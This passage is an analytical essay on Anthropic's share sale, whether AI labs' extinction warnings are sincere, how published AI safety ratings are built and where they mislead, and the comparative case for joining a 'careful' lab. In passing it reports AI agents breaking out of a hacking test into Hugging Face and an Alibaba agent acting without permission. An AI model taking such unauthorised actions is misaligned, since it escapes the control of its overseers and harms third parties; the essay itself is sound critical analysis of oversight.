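Between those two essays, Anthropic prepared to sell shares. In late October, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Amodei about Anthropic telling regulators that AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while raising money that would probably speed up AI development. Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Warren Warns AI Giant Could Leave 'Americans Holding the Bag'* quotes her saying that recent break-ins also made existing safety tests hard to trust.

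Warren asked ten questions, some of them financial, and wanted answers by 3 November. Index providers had dropped the waiting periods for newly listed companies, so funds holding Americans' retirement savings would have to buy Anthropic's shares quickly, even at an inflated price, according to Infobae's *Warren advierte que la salida a bolsa de Anthropic obligará a fondos* (2026). Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Critics Warn of Potential Threat to 'Entire Financial System'* reports that Warren said on the eve of trading that Anthropic had failed to answer for these threats.

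The prospectus probably includes the warning because a company that hides a serious risk from investors can be sued. It is harder to explain why a worried company would want the money. Amodei argues that a leading company can do more than a trailing one to move its rivals towards better practices, though he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. That gives Anthropic a reason to raise money, but the same reason would justify raising almost any amount, so Warren can't use it to judge how much is too much.

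### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Some critics have a simpler explanation, that the companies exaggerate the danger for profit. In their view, warning that AI could end the world also advertises it as capable enough for ordinary work such as accounting. Talk of extinction may also distract from present harms. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that it was pushing aside other dangers, such as military systems that already kill people. The most common suspicion is regulatory capture, in which the companies frighten legislators into passing rules that shut out competitors.

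Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, calls all these stories clearly false. He points first to people with no company to promote. In a large survey of AI researchers, most of them academics, over half put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest award for their work on deep learning, both began campaigning about the danger, Hinton after leaving Google. The third winner, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company and says he isn't worried.

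Alexander's other main argument is that Amodei, Altman and Musk were all talking about AI's dangers before their AI companies existed, so they couldn't have been trying to raise those companies' share prices. Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence with AI safety researchers in 2013, before he worked in technology. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI began, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and asked governments to regulate it. Musk was giving similar warnings in 2014.

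The survey is slightly weaker evidence than Alexander suggests, because the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the question's wording. Even the lower figure is far too high for a marketing campaign to explain. The early statements are stronger evidence, at least about these three men. Together, the survey and the statements make it likely that the fear is sincere, but they can't show that it still guides what the companies do.

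A company can profit from a fear it sincerely holds. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle observed that two groups in the American South supported bans on selling alcohol on Sundays: Baptists, who thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally and wanted less competition. An AI company can have both motives. It may honestly want a law to prevent a catastrophe and, among several laws that might do so, prefer the one that hurts its rivals most.

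Two critics quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* hold roughly this view. Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, finds the timing suspicious because the calls to slow down came when Chinese models were undercutting American ones on price. She thinks the companies have "some safety concerns" and "some commercial anxiety". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute believes many of the safety concerns are genuine, but warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel".

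Regulation can favour large companies even if nobody designs it to. A compliance cost of $50 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 10% for one that earns $500 million. Anthropic's June framework largely avoids this problem by covering only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly research spending exceeds $1 billion. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the covered developers as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and perhaps Meta. Start-ups would be exempt, so the framework would be a poor way to keep them out of the market.

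### Rules that cost their author more

A better test of whether a company puts safety ahead of commercial advantage is whether it supports rules that would burden it more than its competitors, because advantage is a poor explanation for that support. A company that doesn't care about safety can still benefit from a rule that mainly burdens its rivals or, if it is in the lead, from one that slows everyone equally and so keeps it in front.

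Support for limits on chip exports to China fails this test. Amodei wants to keep them, and OpenAI reportedly backs a push in Congress to tighten them. The limits may well make the world safer, but they hold back Anthropic's and OpenAI's Chinese rivals and burden the two companies very little. An outsider learns only a little more from Anthropic's support for SB 53 and the Massachusetts proposal, because the company already published safety reports and worked with outside evaluators.

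Failing the test doesn't prove bad faith, because a careful company already follows many good rules and would have to change little to comply with them. Passing is much stronger evidence. OpenAI would pass if it supported strict limits on testing agents, since it has the most break-ins on record and would have the most to change. Eight states are suing it for a court order to stop further testing of advanced models until it has adequate safeguards, so its lawyers will have to take a position on such limits.

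Amodei wants a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build its successors, and the wording of that rule would matter a great deal to Anthropic. Suppose Anthropic finishes a new model in January and a rival finishes an equally capable one in March. If the wait applied to every company's large improvements, both would wait and Anthropic would keep its lead. If it applied only to a model more capable than any before it, Anthropic would wait and the rival would not. If Anthropic backed the second wording while it was ahead, it would be asking Congress to help its competitors catch up.

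## How far can published safety grades be relied on?

Few job applicants, customers or investors have time to compare the promises, accidents and lobbying of nine companies. Several organisations make the comparison for them and publish grades. The best-known grades come from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

### How the index works

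The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators, which are specific questions such as whether outsiders can test a model before its release. They sorted the indicators into six domains:

- Risk assessment covers how a company tests its current models for dangerous abilities.
- Current harms covers scores on safety tests, privacy, serious incidents and military use.
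- Safety frameworks covers the policies a company has published.
- Existential safety covers plans and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds people.
- Governance covers a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information sharing covers what it discloses and how it deals with legislators.

Most of the evidence came from public documents and the press. The institute also surveyed every company and received answers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai (Zhipu). Seven outside experts graded the companies, with each expert covering the domains they knew best. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged each company's grades within each domain. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

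| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
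| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Existential safety is the weakest domain in the Future of Life Institute's index. Anthropic shared the top grade, a D+, although one reviewer called its plan for reducing the danger "sensible but entirely inadequate". The index's web page says that no company exceeds C- in this domain, which is true but too generous, because no company reached C-. In the previous edition, in December 2025, no company scored above D, according to The Independent.

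The letter grades also depend on where the boundaries fall. A company needs 2.3 for a C+, so OpenAI's 2.28 is a C in the table, although the report's text calls it a C+. If the institute had rounded to the nearest grade, Anthropic would have received a B-, and xAI and DeepSeek would each have received a D-. The results reported in the news, that no company had beaten a C+ and that three had failed, therefore depended partly on the rounding rule.

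### When one failure is enough

Averaging the domain grades puts Anthropic 0.38 points ahead of OpenAI. If the institute had graded each company by its weakest domain instead, Anthropic and OpenAI would both have received a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six an F. Those six include Meta and Mistral, even though Meta's average is four times Mistral's.

Anthropic's lead comes from its scores in governance, information sharing, current harms and safety frameworks. A zero in existential safety would have lowered its average by less than 0.3, and it would still have come first with a C+. Scoring about a quarter of a point higher in information sharing would have raised its overall grade to a B- without any change in its ability to control a dangerous model.

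Averaging a company's grades makes sense when strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, but it works badly when a single failure is enough to cause a disaster. In an invented example, preventing a catastrophe requires a company to recognise a dangerous model, keep it under control and stop anyone from stealing it, and success at each task is independent of the others. One company has a 90% chance of managing each of the first two and a 20% chance of managing the third. Another has a 60% chance of managing each. The first company has the higher average, 67% against 60%, but its chance of managing all three is only 16%, against 22% for the second. The second company is therefore safer, and comparing the companies' lowest figures instead of their averages would show this.

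The weakest-domain rule leaves out everything a company does in other domains. It also makes little sense for some of the index's domains, since publishing too little doesn't make a company lose control of a model. Some precautions also back each other up, as when monitoring catches a danger that testing missed. The rule works best for domains where failure alone could allow a catastrophe. Existential safety is the clearest example, and Anthropic and OpenAI have the same published grade there, a D+. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic leads five of the six domains, so it may be slightly ahead in this one too, but a D+ covers only scores from 1.3 to 1.7, so any lead is at most 0.4 points.

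The overall grade also mixes catastrophic risk with other matters. The current harms domain includes privacy, watermarks on AI-generated content and lawsuits over chatbots' alleged part in suicides. A company can handle these well and still have no plan for controlling a more capable model. Z.ai and Alibaba finished above xAI largely because xAI failed in this domain, where reviewers cited reports that people had used Grok to generate sexual images of children. Without current harms, the three companies would have scored about the same.

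### Two other ratings

SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on risk management, grades only what companies promise. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scores 0% on a practice its framework doesn't mention and 100% on one the framework commits to in exemplary detail. Vague wording loses marks, so a company that says it "may consider" pausing scores lower than one that says it "will" pause.

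Anthropic scored highest at 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best promise any rival had made on each criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low marks. But the criteria describe an ideal borrowed from much older industries, and 34% doesn't mean that Anthropic has done a third of what safety requires.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures how much AI developers disclose. Researchers at Stanford and other universities scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, on topics such as training data, the model's basic design and its effects after release.

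| | Future of Life Institute | SaferAI | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Safety practices in six domains | Commitments in safety frameworks | Disclosure about models and companies |
| Main evidence | Public documents, press reports and a survey | The frameworks alone | Reports by the companies or, for six of them, by the researchers |
| How it reaches a score | Reviewers' grades, averaged | Weighted criteria | Points on 100 indicators |
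| Highest | Anthropic, 2.66 out of 4.3 | Anthropic, 34% | IBM, 95 out of 100 |
| Lowest | Mistral, 0.33 | Cohere, 8% | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |

Transparency can be very different from safety. IBM scored 95 for transparency, but the other two ratings don't cover IBM, and a company can be open about a model that was never likely to be dangerous. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, although both let anyone download their models.

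The ratings differ on several companies. The Future of Life Institute ranks Google DeepMind well above Meta, while SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework describes specific threats in more detail, whereas Google's relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". They note that AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also counts research and model documentation, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Google may do more for safety than Meta but promise less, so an applicant for a research job and a regulator drafting rules could reasonably prefer different rankings.

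OpenAI comes second in the first two ratings. But among the six companies Stanford has scored since 2023, OpenAI fell from second to last, while Anthropic rose to second. xAI's ratings are harder to reconcile. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that the company shares no information about its models' risks or how it reduces them, yet SaferAI ranks it second of 12 for describing how those risks could lead to harm. The raters probably gave credit for different documents.

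Agreement between the ratings can also mislead. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both put Anthropic first, but the institute used SaferAI's indicators for its safety frameworks domain and drew on SaferAI's evidence. The institute's reviewers did their own scoring, so their verdict is a second opinion on much of the same material. They also graded a later version of Anthropic's policy. SaferAI had scored the May 2025 version, before Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, and the percentages here predate that update.

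### Grading what companies choose to publish

All three ratings depend on what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It left out how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this. That is a large gap, since a thief who copied the weights could remove the model's safeguards.

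A company can therefore lose marks by saying less, even if nothing else changes. In 2026, xAI failed for the first time to answer the institute's survey, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. The reviewers also had reasons to mark it down for its reported conduct, so nobody outside the panel can tell how much not answering lowered its marks.

Cooperation with Stanford has fallen too. In 2024, 74% of the companies the researchers approached agreed to submit reports, but only 30% did in 2025. The researchers had to compile Anthropic's and Mistral's reports themselves. The average score fell by 17 points that year, but the researchers had made several indicators harder, so the whole drop can't be attributed to greater secrecy.

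Even detailed documents are weak evidence of what a company does. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may be too low for a company with careful staff and a sparse framework, and too high for one that writes well but ignores its own rules. They also check whether a framework has thresholds for dangerous abilities, but not whether those thresholds are low enough to be useful. xAI's draft framework included specific thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on tests of hacking ability when xAI released the model in July 2025. The final framework, published the next month, omitted those thresholds.

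The graders reply that companies ought to publish the practices being graded, so a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate precautions. This argument is persuasive for decisions the public needs to check, such as who can stop a release, but less so for defences against theft, which may need to stay secret.

In some domains, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers considered companies' conduct as well as their policies. They found that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies, and criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. This gives the index an advantage over a rating based only on documents, though reviewers can count only cases that became public.

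### Seven reviewers and no fixed weights

The institute let its reviewers decide how much each indicator should count so that they could emphasise what they thought most important, and it admits that this makes grades less consistent. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its old policy had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Anthropic still received the highest grade for its framework, and reviewers praised its detailed definitions and its plans for outside review. A reviewer who cared most about whether the company would stop might have reversed the ranking.

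The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means that every reviewer gave a C or that half gave an A and half an F. Confidentiality may help reviewers grade honestly if they expect to work with the companies later, but the institute could keep that benefit and still publish the range of grades without names. SaferAI published a score, quotations and its reasons for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, so readers who disagree can see exactly where.

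Small gaps between companies mean very little. Z.ai beat Alibaba by 0.01. If one of four reviewers in a single domain had graded Alibaba a third of a letter grade higher, its overall score would have risen by slightly more than 0.01. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is much more reliable, because the panel would have had to raise OpenAI by more than a third of a letter grade in every domain to close it.

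### Writing to the rubric

A company that knows the questions can improve its grade by writing better answers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025) listed ways companies could raise their scores "with relatively modest effort". It suggested that Anthropic publish its full whistleblowing policy, as OpenAI had. By the summer of 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI among the nine companies had published one.

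This may have been a real improvement. Employees with a published policy know where to take a warning and can point to the company's promise not to punish them. But even the best policies scored at or near zero on how companies investigate reports and check that the system works, both of which take more effort than publishing a document. To tell whether the policy changed anything, an outsider would need to know how many employees had used it and what happened to them.

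Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that companies' growing participation showed that they cared. Their participation may reflect concern about safety or just about their grade. The July 2026 recommendations would be harder to satisfy with documents alone, since they include restoring Anthropic's commitment to pause, ending the power of OpenAI's leaders to overrule their safety advisers, and building a substantial safety team at xAI.

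Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. This gives it a reason to promise less, while the ratings reward it for promising more. If regulators enforced the law strictly, a detailed framework would become better evidence of what a company does, because the company would risk fines by publishing promises it did not mean to keep.

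### The raters' own interests

The Future of Life Institute is not a neutral examiner, because it has long campaigned for drastic action on AI. Tegmark signed the "MisAnthropic" statement on the eve of Anthropic's share sale. Axios points out that several of the reviewers share the institute's concerns. One of them, Stuart Russell, gave dire warnings about AI at a United Nations conference in the week the grades appeared. Another, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, and her colleague Nathan Calvin later criticised Anthropic's draft bill. One indicator measures whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, so agreeing with the institute's cause can raise a company's grade.

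The institute says it chose reviewers who had relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest, and asked them to apply the same absolute standards to every company. It also acknowledges that their backgrounds shape their judgements. The institute wants companies to stop building superintelligence, so it has an obvious reason to mark all of them harshly, but less reason to favour one over another. Its ranking is therefore easier to trust than the severity of its grades. A reader who thinks catastrophe is unlikely might accept that Anthropic has done more than Meta and still reject both grades.

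Mistral made a more specific complaint to Axios, saying that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download, because their customers choose and build the safety controls. It also argued that letting a few companies decide in secret what is safe is a risk. The complaint about downloadable models is partly fair, since one indicator measures whether a company stops users from retraining a model to remove its safeguards, which is very hard once they have their own copy. But openness doesn't explain why Mistral has no safety framework, though it promised in Seoul to publish one. Leaving safety to customers is also a problem for catastrophic risk, because some customers may want to do harm.

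The other raters also have ties to AI companies, which they disclose. SaferAI helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, then ranked G42 third. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) states that Klyman joined Google in October 2025, after the team had settled the scores, and that a colleague independently reviewed his work.

### Did the grades foresee what happened next?

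The reviewers received their evidence on 3 June, a few weeks before the public began to learn of the year's break-ins. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all had failures by then. The index has an indicator for serious incidents, but the reviewers could not mark companies down for incidents that nobody had disclosed.

OpenAI scored highest in risk assessment, with 2.54 according to MITSMR Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. Within six weeks of the cut-off, its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. The indicators in that domain cover how thoroughly a company tests for dangerous abilities and whether outsiders take part, but not whether the test is properly sealed off or whether staff act on alarms. A company that runs more dangerous tests can earn a better grade and also have more chances for a test to go wrong. The Future of Life Institute had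 warned that its method might undervalue safety culture because it is hard to measure, and OpenAI's handling of the early alerts was partly a matter of culture.

The reviewers' comments were more accurate than their grades. They wrote that companies were not examining the risks of using models internally, and that OpenAI had finished outside testing only after a period of broad internal use. They also noted that an Alibaba agent had acted without permission, though they thought Alibaba had handled it properly. No company scored above D+ in the existential safety domain, which covers the monitoring of models inside companies. Those low grades were a fair warning about the industry, but readers couldn't use them to predict which company would fail first.

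The main known break-ins of 2026 came from the four companies with the highest overall grades. Incident counts are a poor way to rank companies, but a good grade clearly did not guarantee that a company could contain its agents.

The grades for information sharing were somewhat better at predicting how companies would respond. Anthropic, with the highest grade, was the only one of the four to speak publicly first, and Meta, with the lowest, waited for a news report. But Google also waited for one, and it had the same B- as OpenAI. Four companies are too few to show whether the grades are useful or matched by chance. Raters could test their grades more fairly by publishing, with each one, what they expect the company to do. For example, they could predict that a company with a B for information sharing will disclose a serious incident within a month of finding it.

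## Does being safer than its rivals make a company worth trusting?

Anthropic's first place in the Future of Life Institute's index means that the reviewers judged it safer than its rivals, but its D+ for existential safety suggests that they did not think it was safe enough. Yet much of the case for working at Anthropic, investing in it or hoping it stays ahead depends on its being safer than its rivals.

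### Better them than somebody worse

The argument usually has four steps:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI, whether or not any particular company takes part.
2. Some of the companies that might build it are more careful than others.
3. It is therefore better for the careful ones to lead.
4. People who worry about the danger should therefore support the careful ones, for example by working for them or investing in them.

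Dubach (2026), in *Two Anthropics*, traces the first step of this argument to Anthropic's founders, who believed that powerful AI would arrive whether or not safety-minded developers reached the frontier. According to *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to one of Max Tegmark's posts, Tegmark thinks people who make this argument call superintelligence inevitable, blaming capitalism, weak regulation or China, and conclude that their own company or country should build it first.

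The argument is older than Anthropic. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if somebody other than Google developed it first. They founded OpenAI that December. In 2021 some of its executives left to start Anthropic, and in 2023 Musk presented xAI as a safer alternative to both OpenAI and Google. Each company was supposed to be more careful than the existing ones, but it also added a competitor to the race.

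Even if all four steps are right, they only give someone a reason to prefer one company to another. If a passenger has to cross a river and both ferries leak, she should take the one that leaks less, but she shouldn't assume it will get her across. Trusting a developer with catastrophic risk requires a further premise, that the company meets an adequate standard of safety. That standard can't depend on how bad the other companies are. The third step would be just as true if the careful company had a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rivals had a 50% chance.

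### Carlsmith's case for joining Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent about seven years studying AI risks at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. In November 2025 he left to help Anthropic write the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He explained his decision in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, where he was unusually frank about his new employer.

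He thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world on balance, though he is less sure than he would like to be. Frontier developers are well placed to do useful things, such as studying alignment in the most capable models, publishing evidence of frightening behaviour and pressing for regulation, and he thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. He weighs this against its part in speeding up the race and the chance that it will release something dangerous itself. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic.

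Carlsmith cautions in his footnotes that imagining the world without Anthropic may mislead, because its staff would be doing other work, some of which might be valuable. He is also wary of any case for the company that relies on it doing the right thing at a significant cost to its business, especially a crippling one. He is therefore most confident about the benefits Anthropic can provide without seriously hurting its business.

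Elsewhere in the post, Carlsmith says he thinks the technology has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic has a "serious chance" of causing that outcome or playing an important part in it. He says no developer has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He spent much of the previous year working out the most promising plan he could, and became more pessimistic as a result.

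His plan depends on people being lucky enough to control superintelligent systems without first making rapid scientific advances, or on getting weaker AI systems to make those advances. The weaker systems might be faulty, or might even be working against the people using them. Their results would become harder for researchers to check, and researchers could not learn by trial and error from a failure that killed everyone. Ten months later Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, who agrees that the company has no plan yet, added that it was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

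Carlsmith does not think the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence currently justify the risk of building it. He thinks the only possible justification is that somebody else might build it anyway, and even that can be a bad excuse, as when someone just wants to take part. He would like governments and companies to ensure that nobody builds it until people understand how to do so safely. He writes that in a wiser world, no company, including Anthropic, would have permission to try.

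He does not conclude that Anthropic should shut down on its own, but he thinks a time may come when it should drop out of the race, perhaps to focus on advocacy or on alignment research that it gives away. He wishes he were more confident that it would.

One reader replied that Carlsmith's post was "a full justification for not working at Anthropic" that ended with the opposite conclusion. But his argument about what the world should allow is consistent with his decision to join, which is about what one person should do given what the world does allow. He also thinks that someone can do good from inside a harmful organisation, so his decision did not depend on judging the company favourably.

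The presence of safety researchers at Anthropic can be taken as an endorsement of the company. Carlsmith worried that people like him would encourage "wrongful amounts of trust in the company", and he published his criticisms partly to prevent this. His favourable comparison of Anthropic with its rivals deserves some caution, because he had already accepted a job there when he wrote it and he relied more on intuition than calculation. His statement that Anthropic lacks an adequate plan is more persuasive, because a new recruit has no obvious reason to invent it.

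### Would the rivals slow down?

Many people think of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by competing, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if they all held back. If that is right, all developers would like to slow down together, and a company that races is part of the problem.

Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours in July 2025 that this explains almost nothing about AI. He thinks too many of the competitors don't want to slow down, because they don't believe in the danger or don't care about it. If Anthropic withdrew, he said, they would be delighted at their better chance of winning. He would expect only a slight slowdown even if everyone who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies. He compared the situation to being surrounded by tigers in the wilderness, where fighting back doesn't betray any agreement with the tigers.

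Carlsmith makes a related point about a more sophisticated argument for restraint. Some theories of rational choice tell people to act as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons as they do. On such a theory, Anthropic should follow the policy it wants every developer to follow. But a developer that will race whatever anyone else does reasons differently, so it would not match Anthropic's restraint.

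Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, objected that the remaining companies might feel less pressure to hurry if a leading competitor dropped out. Karnofsky thought progress would slow mainly because fewer people would be working on it. Wiblin also suggested that the prisoner's dilemma had described the situation better around 2019, when there were few developers and their leaders were more anxious about the technology. Karnofsky partly agreed, but said people would have made little use of any time gained then.

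The history partly supports Wiblin's point. The journalist Karen Hao reports that Google, which invented the design behind modern language models, did not fully commit to them until ChatGPT's success alarmed its executives. At OpenAI, Amodei had pressed to make GPT-3 as large as possible, while some colleagues preferred to go gradually. He hoped that a long lead would leave time to make the models safe before release. Somebody else would probably have built such systems eventually, but perhaps years later, and people who feared the technology helped make them arrive sooner.

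Wiblin's last objection was that the leaders of other companies might secretly want to slow down. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he would have "egg on my face" if they did, and that he would be astonished if this were true of Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or the people working on AI in China. He also thought almost nothing would change if everyone in the industry said what they believed. *safety researchers should take public stance*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, contains a similar disagreement. One participant supports a global ban or pause on the most advanced AI, while another doubts that the silence of developers' safety staff is a major obstacle to one.

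Fourteen months after the interview, Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis supported Amodei's call to pace the development of AI. This counts somewhat against Karnofsky, although praising an essay doesn't show that any of them would slow down if the others did. If the leaders of several top developers do want an agreement, they can't treat the race as something that only other people are causing, because they could help to stop it, at least among themselves. There is much less evidence about what the Chinese developers would do.

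As Karnofsky describes it, the case for Anthropic is comparative, and he does not claim that racing makes the world safe. He told 80,000 Hours that humanity's handling of AI deserved close to zero out of ten, and that he saw no way to get the risk really low unless government policy played an important part. He said people who take his approach have to accept that "the goal is to make the situation better" and not to make it good.

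### When a careful company adds to the danger

Whether a careful company reduces the overall risk depends on whether it replaces a careless one or competes with it. Suppose a careful company has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it builds a very powerful system, and a rival has a 20% chance. If both build one and their risks are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 28%, because the world is safe only if both companies avoid causing one.

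| What happens | Chance of avoiding a catastrophe | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Only the rival builds | 80% | 20% |
| The careful company replaces the rival | 90% | 10% |
| Both build | 90% × 80% = 72% | 28% |
| Both build, and competition raises the rival's risk to 25% | 90% × 75% = 67.5% | 32.5% |

These figures are invented, but they show why it can be better for the careful company to build the system instead of its rival, but not better for it to join in. The careful company is the safer of the two in all three cases, yet it halves the risk only if it takes the rival's place. If it adds another system alongside the rival's, the risk rises by 8 percentage points, or by 12.5 if its arrival makes the rival hurry.

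A defender could reply that only the first very powerful system will matter, because whoever builds it could use it to stop or overtake everyone else. If the two companies are equally likely to be first, the risk is the average of 10% and 20%, which is 15%, compared with 20% if the rival were alone. But if racing makes both companies hurry and adds five percentage points to each one's risk, the average rises to 20%, and the careful company hasn't reduced the risk by taking part.

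The defender's other reply is that a careful company can make its rival safer. In the example where both build, the company would have to cut the rival's risk from 20% to about 11% to cancel out the risk it adds. That is a large reduction to expect from setting a good example. The reduction needed from each rival is smaller when there are more of them. If four rivals are already building, each with an independent 20% risk, the total risk is 59%, and a careful fifth company raises it to 63%. To offset that increase, the company would only have to cut each rival's risk to just under 18%.

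### Do careful companies raise their rivals' standards?

Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that a careful developer can help in three ways. It can invent safety measures that are cheap enough for others to copy. If its reputation attracts good researchers, competitors have to become more responsible to recruit them. It can also use its models to find out how dangerous AI is and tell everyone, which helps even if no competitor changes anything.

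Karnofsky's model for the cheap measures is the campaign that asked food companies to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs. Activists often needed no more than a handful of protesters to get a pledge, and once some companies had agreed, others followed quickly. Karnofsky says this worked because the change cost the companies little and helped the animals a good deal. He thinks AI companies could adopt many such measures without losing the race.

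Safety frameworks are probably the best example of a practice that spread. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with a framework that December, and Google DeepMind did the same in May 2024. Also that May, 16 companies promised in Seoul to write their own. Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit, because METR (then called ARC Evals) had also been promoting the idea and the British government was asking companies for such policies. A more recent example is Anthropic's promise in September 2026 to let evaluators work inside the company, which OpenAI matched the same month.

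Companies may also copy rivals that rank below them. Anthropic, for example, published its whistleblowing policy after OpenAI published its own. A developer may improve its competitors' behaviour in some respect without being especially careful overall.

Weaker standards can spread in the same way. Six months after Anthropic gave itself room to loosen its limits if a careless rival got ahead, OpenAI did much the same. Nothing shows that OpenAI copied the idea, but the timing is about as suggestive as it is for the frameworks. Anyone who credits Anthropic with raising standards on this kind of evidence should also consider whether it helped lower them.

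Some safety work may have sped up the AI race. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began partly as alignment research and is now common across the industry. Oliver Habryka (2023), in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, guesses that it removed an obstacle to selling AI and so brought in a lot of investment. Karnofsky acknowledges the related criticism that such methods spread because they make products more useful, and says people still disagree about whether the methods lead to safer AI.

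The egg campaign also suggests that companies will readily copy a measure that is easy to adopt, but not one that requires a large sacrifice. Stopping work on a dangerous model could make a company lose its lead, and no developer can make that sacrifice small for its competitors. Karnofsky believes that small sacrifices can make AI much safer. If so, a careful company's influence might outweigh the risk it adds, but nobody has measured how much safer any rival has become because of Anthropic. The best evidence would be a rival's internal records showing that it adopted a burdensome precaution in response to Anthropic, when neither the law nor its customers required it.

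### Relying on the leaders' character

Habryka ran an office in Berkeley for people working on AI safety and related causes. In January 2023, while explaining why he was closing it, he described what he took to be Anthropic's plan. The company would do a lot of research that made AI more capable, gain influence, and then be "more-reasonable" than the others when AI became really dangerous. He didn't think the plan was bound to fail, but it depended on trusting Anthropic's leaders.

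Habryka had recent experience of misplaced trust. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed two months earlier, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a prominent donor to the same causes. Habryka wrote that he could judge the moral character of Anthropic's leaders only slightly better than he had been able to judge that of FTX's leaders. Without trust in Anthropic's leaders, he saw the company as just another competitor in an arms race.

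The comparative argument was supposed to let people support a company without trusting it. Habryka objects that supporters must still trust its leaders to be more careful than their rivals at the end as well as at the beginning. Outsiders now have more evidence than he had when he raised this objection, such as Anthropic's refusal of the US defence department's terms, but they have not yet seen Anthropic's leaders face the high-stakes decision on which the plan depends.

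### Whether anyone may build it

Other critics of Anthropic object to the whole calculation. They see no principle by which one company may build a technology that might kill everyone but others may not. They argue that if several people are planning to murder Bob, choosing a method slightly less likely to work doesn't give anyone the right to try.

Defenders reply that a surgeon may perform a dangerous operation on a dying patient if it improves the patient's chances. Critics answer that the public, unlike the patient, has not agreed to the risk. Defenders also argue that many people who think nuclear weapons are terrible would not want their own country to give them up alone. Critics think the rule against building something that could kill everyone matters most when people believe they have a good reason to break it, because each builder can easily persuade itself that it is the exception.

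A rule like this is a good basis for a law, which could stop every developer at once. It doesn't help anyone choose between companies, since it rules them all out. Someone who accepts it can still believe Anthropic is less dangerous than xAI, but they must reject the last step of the argument, because being less dangerous than xAI is no reason to help with something nobody should be doing.

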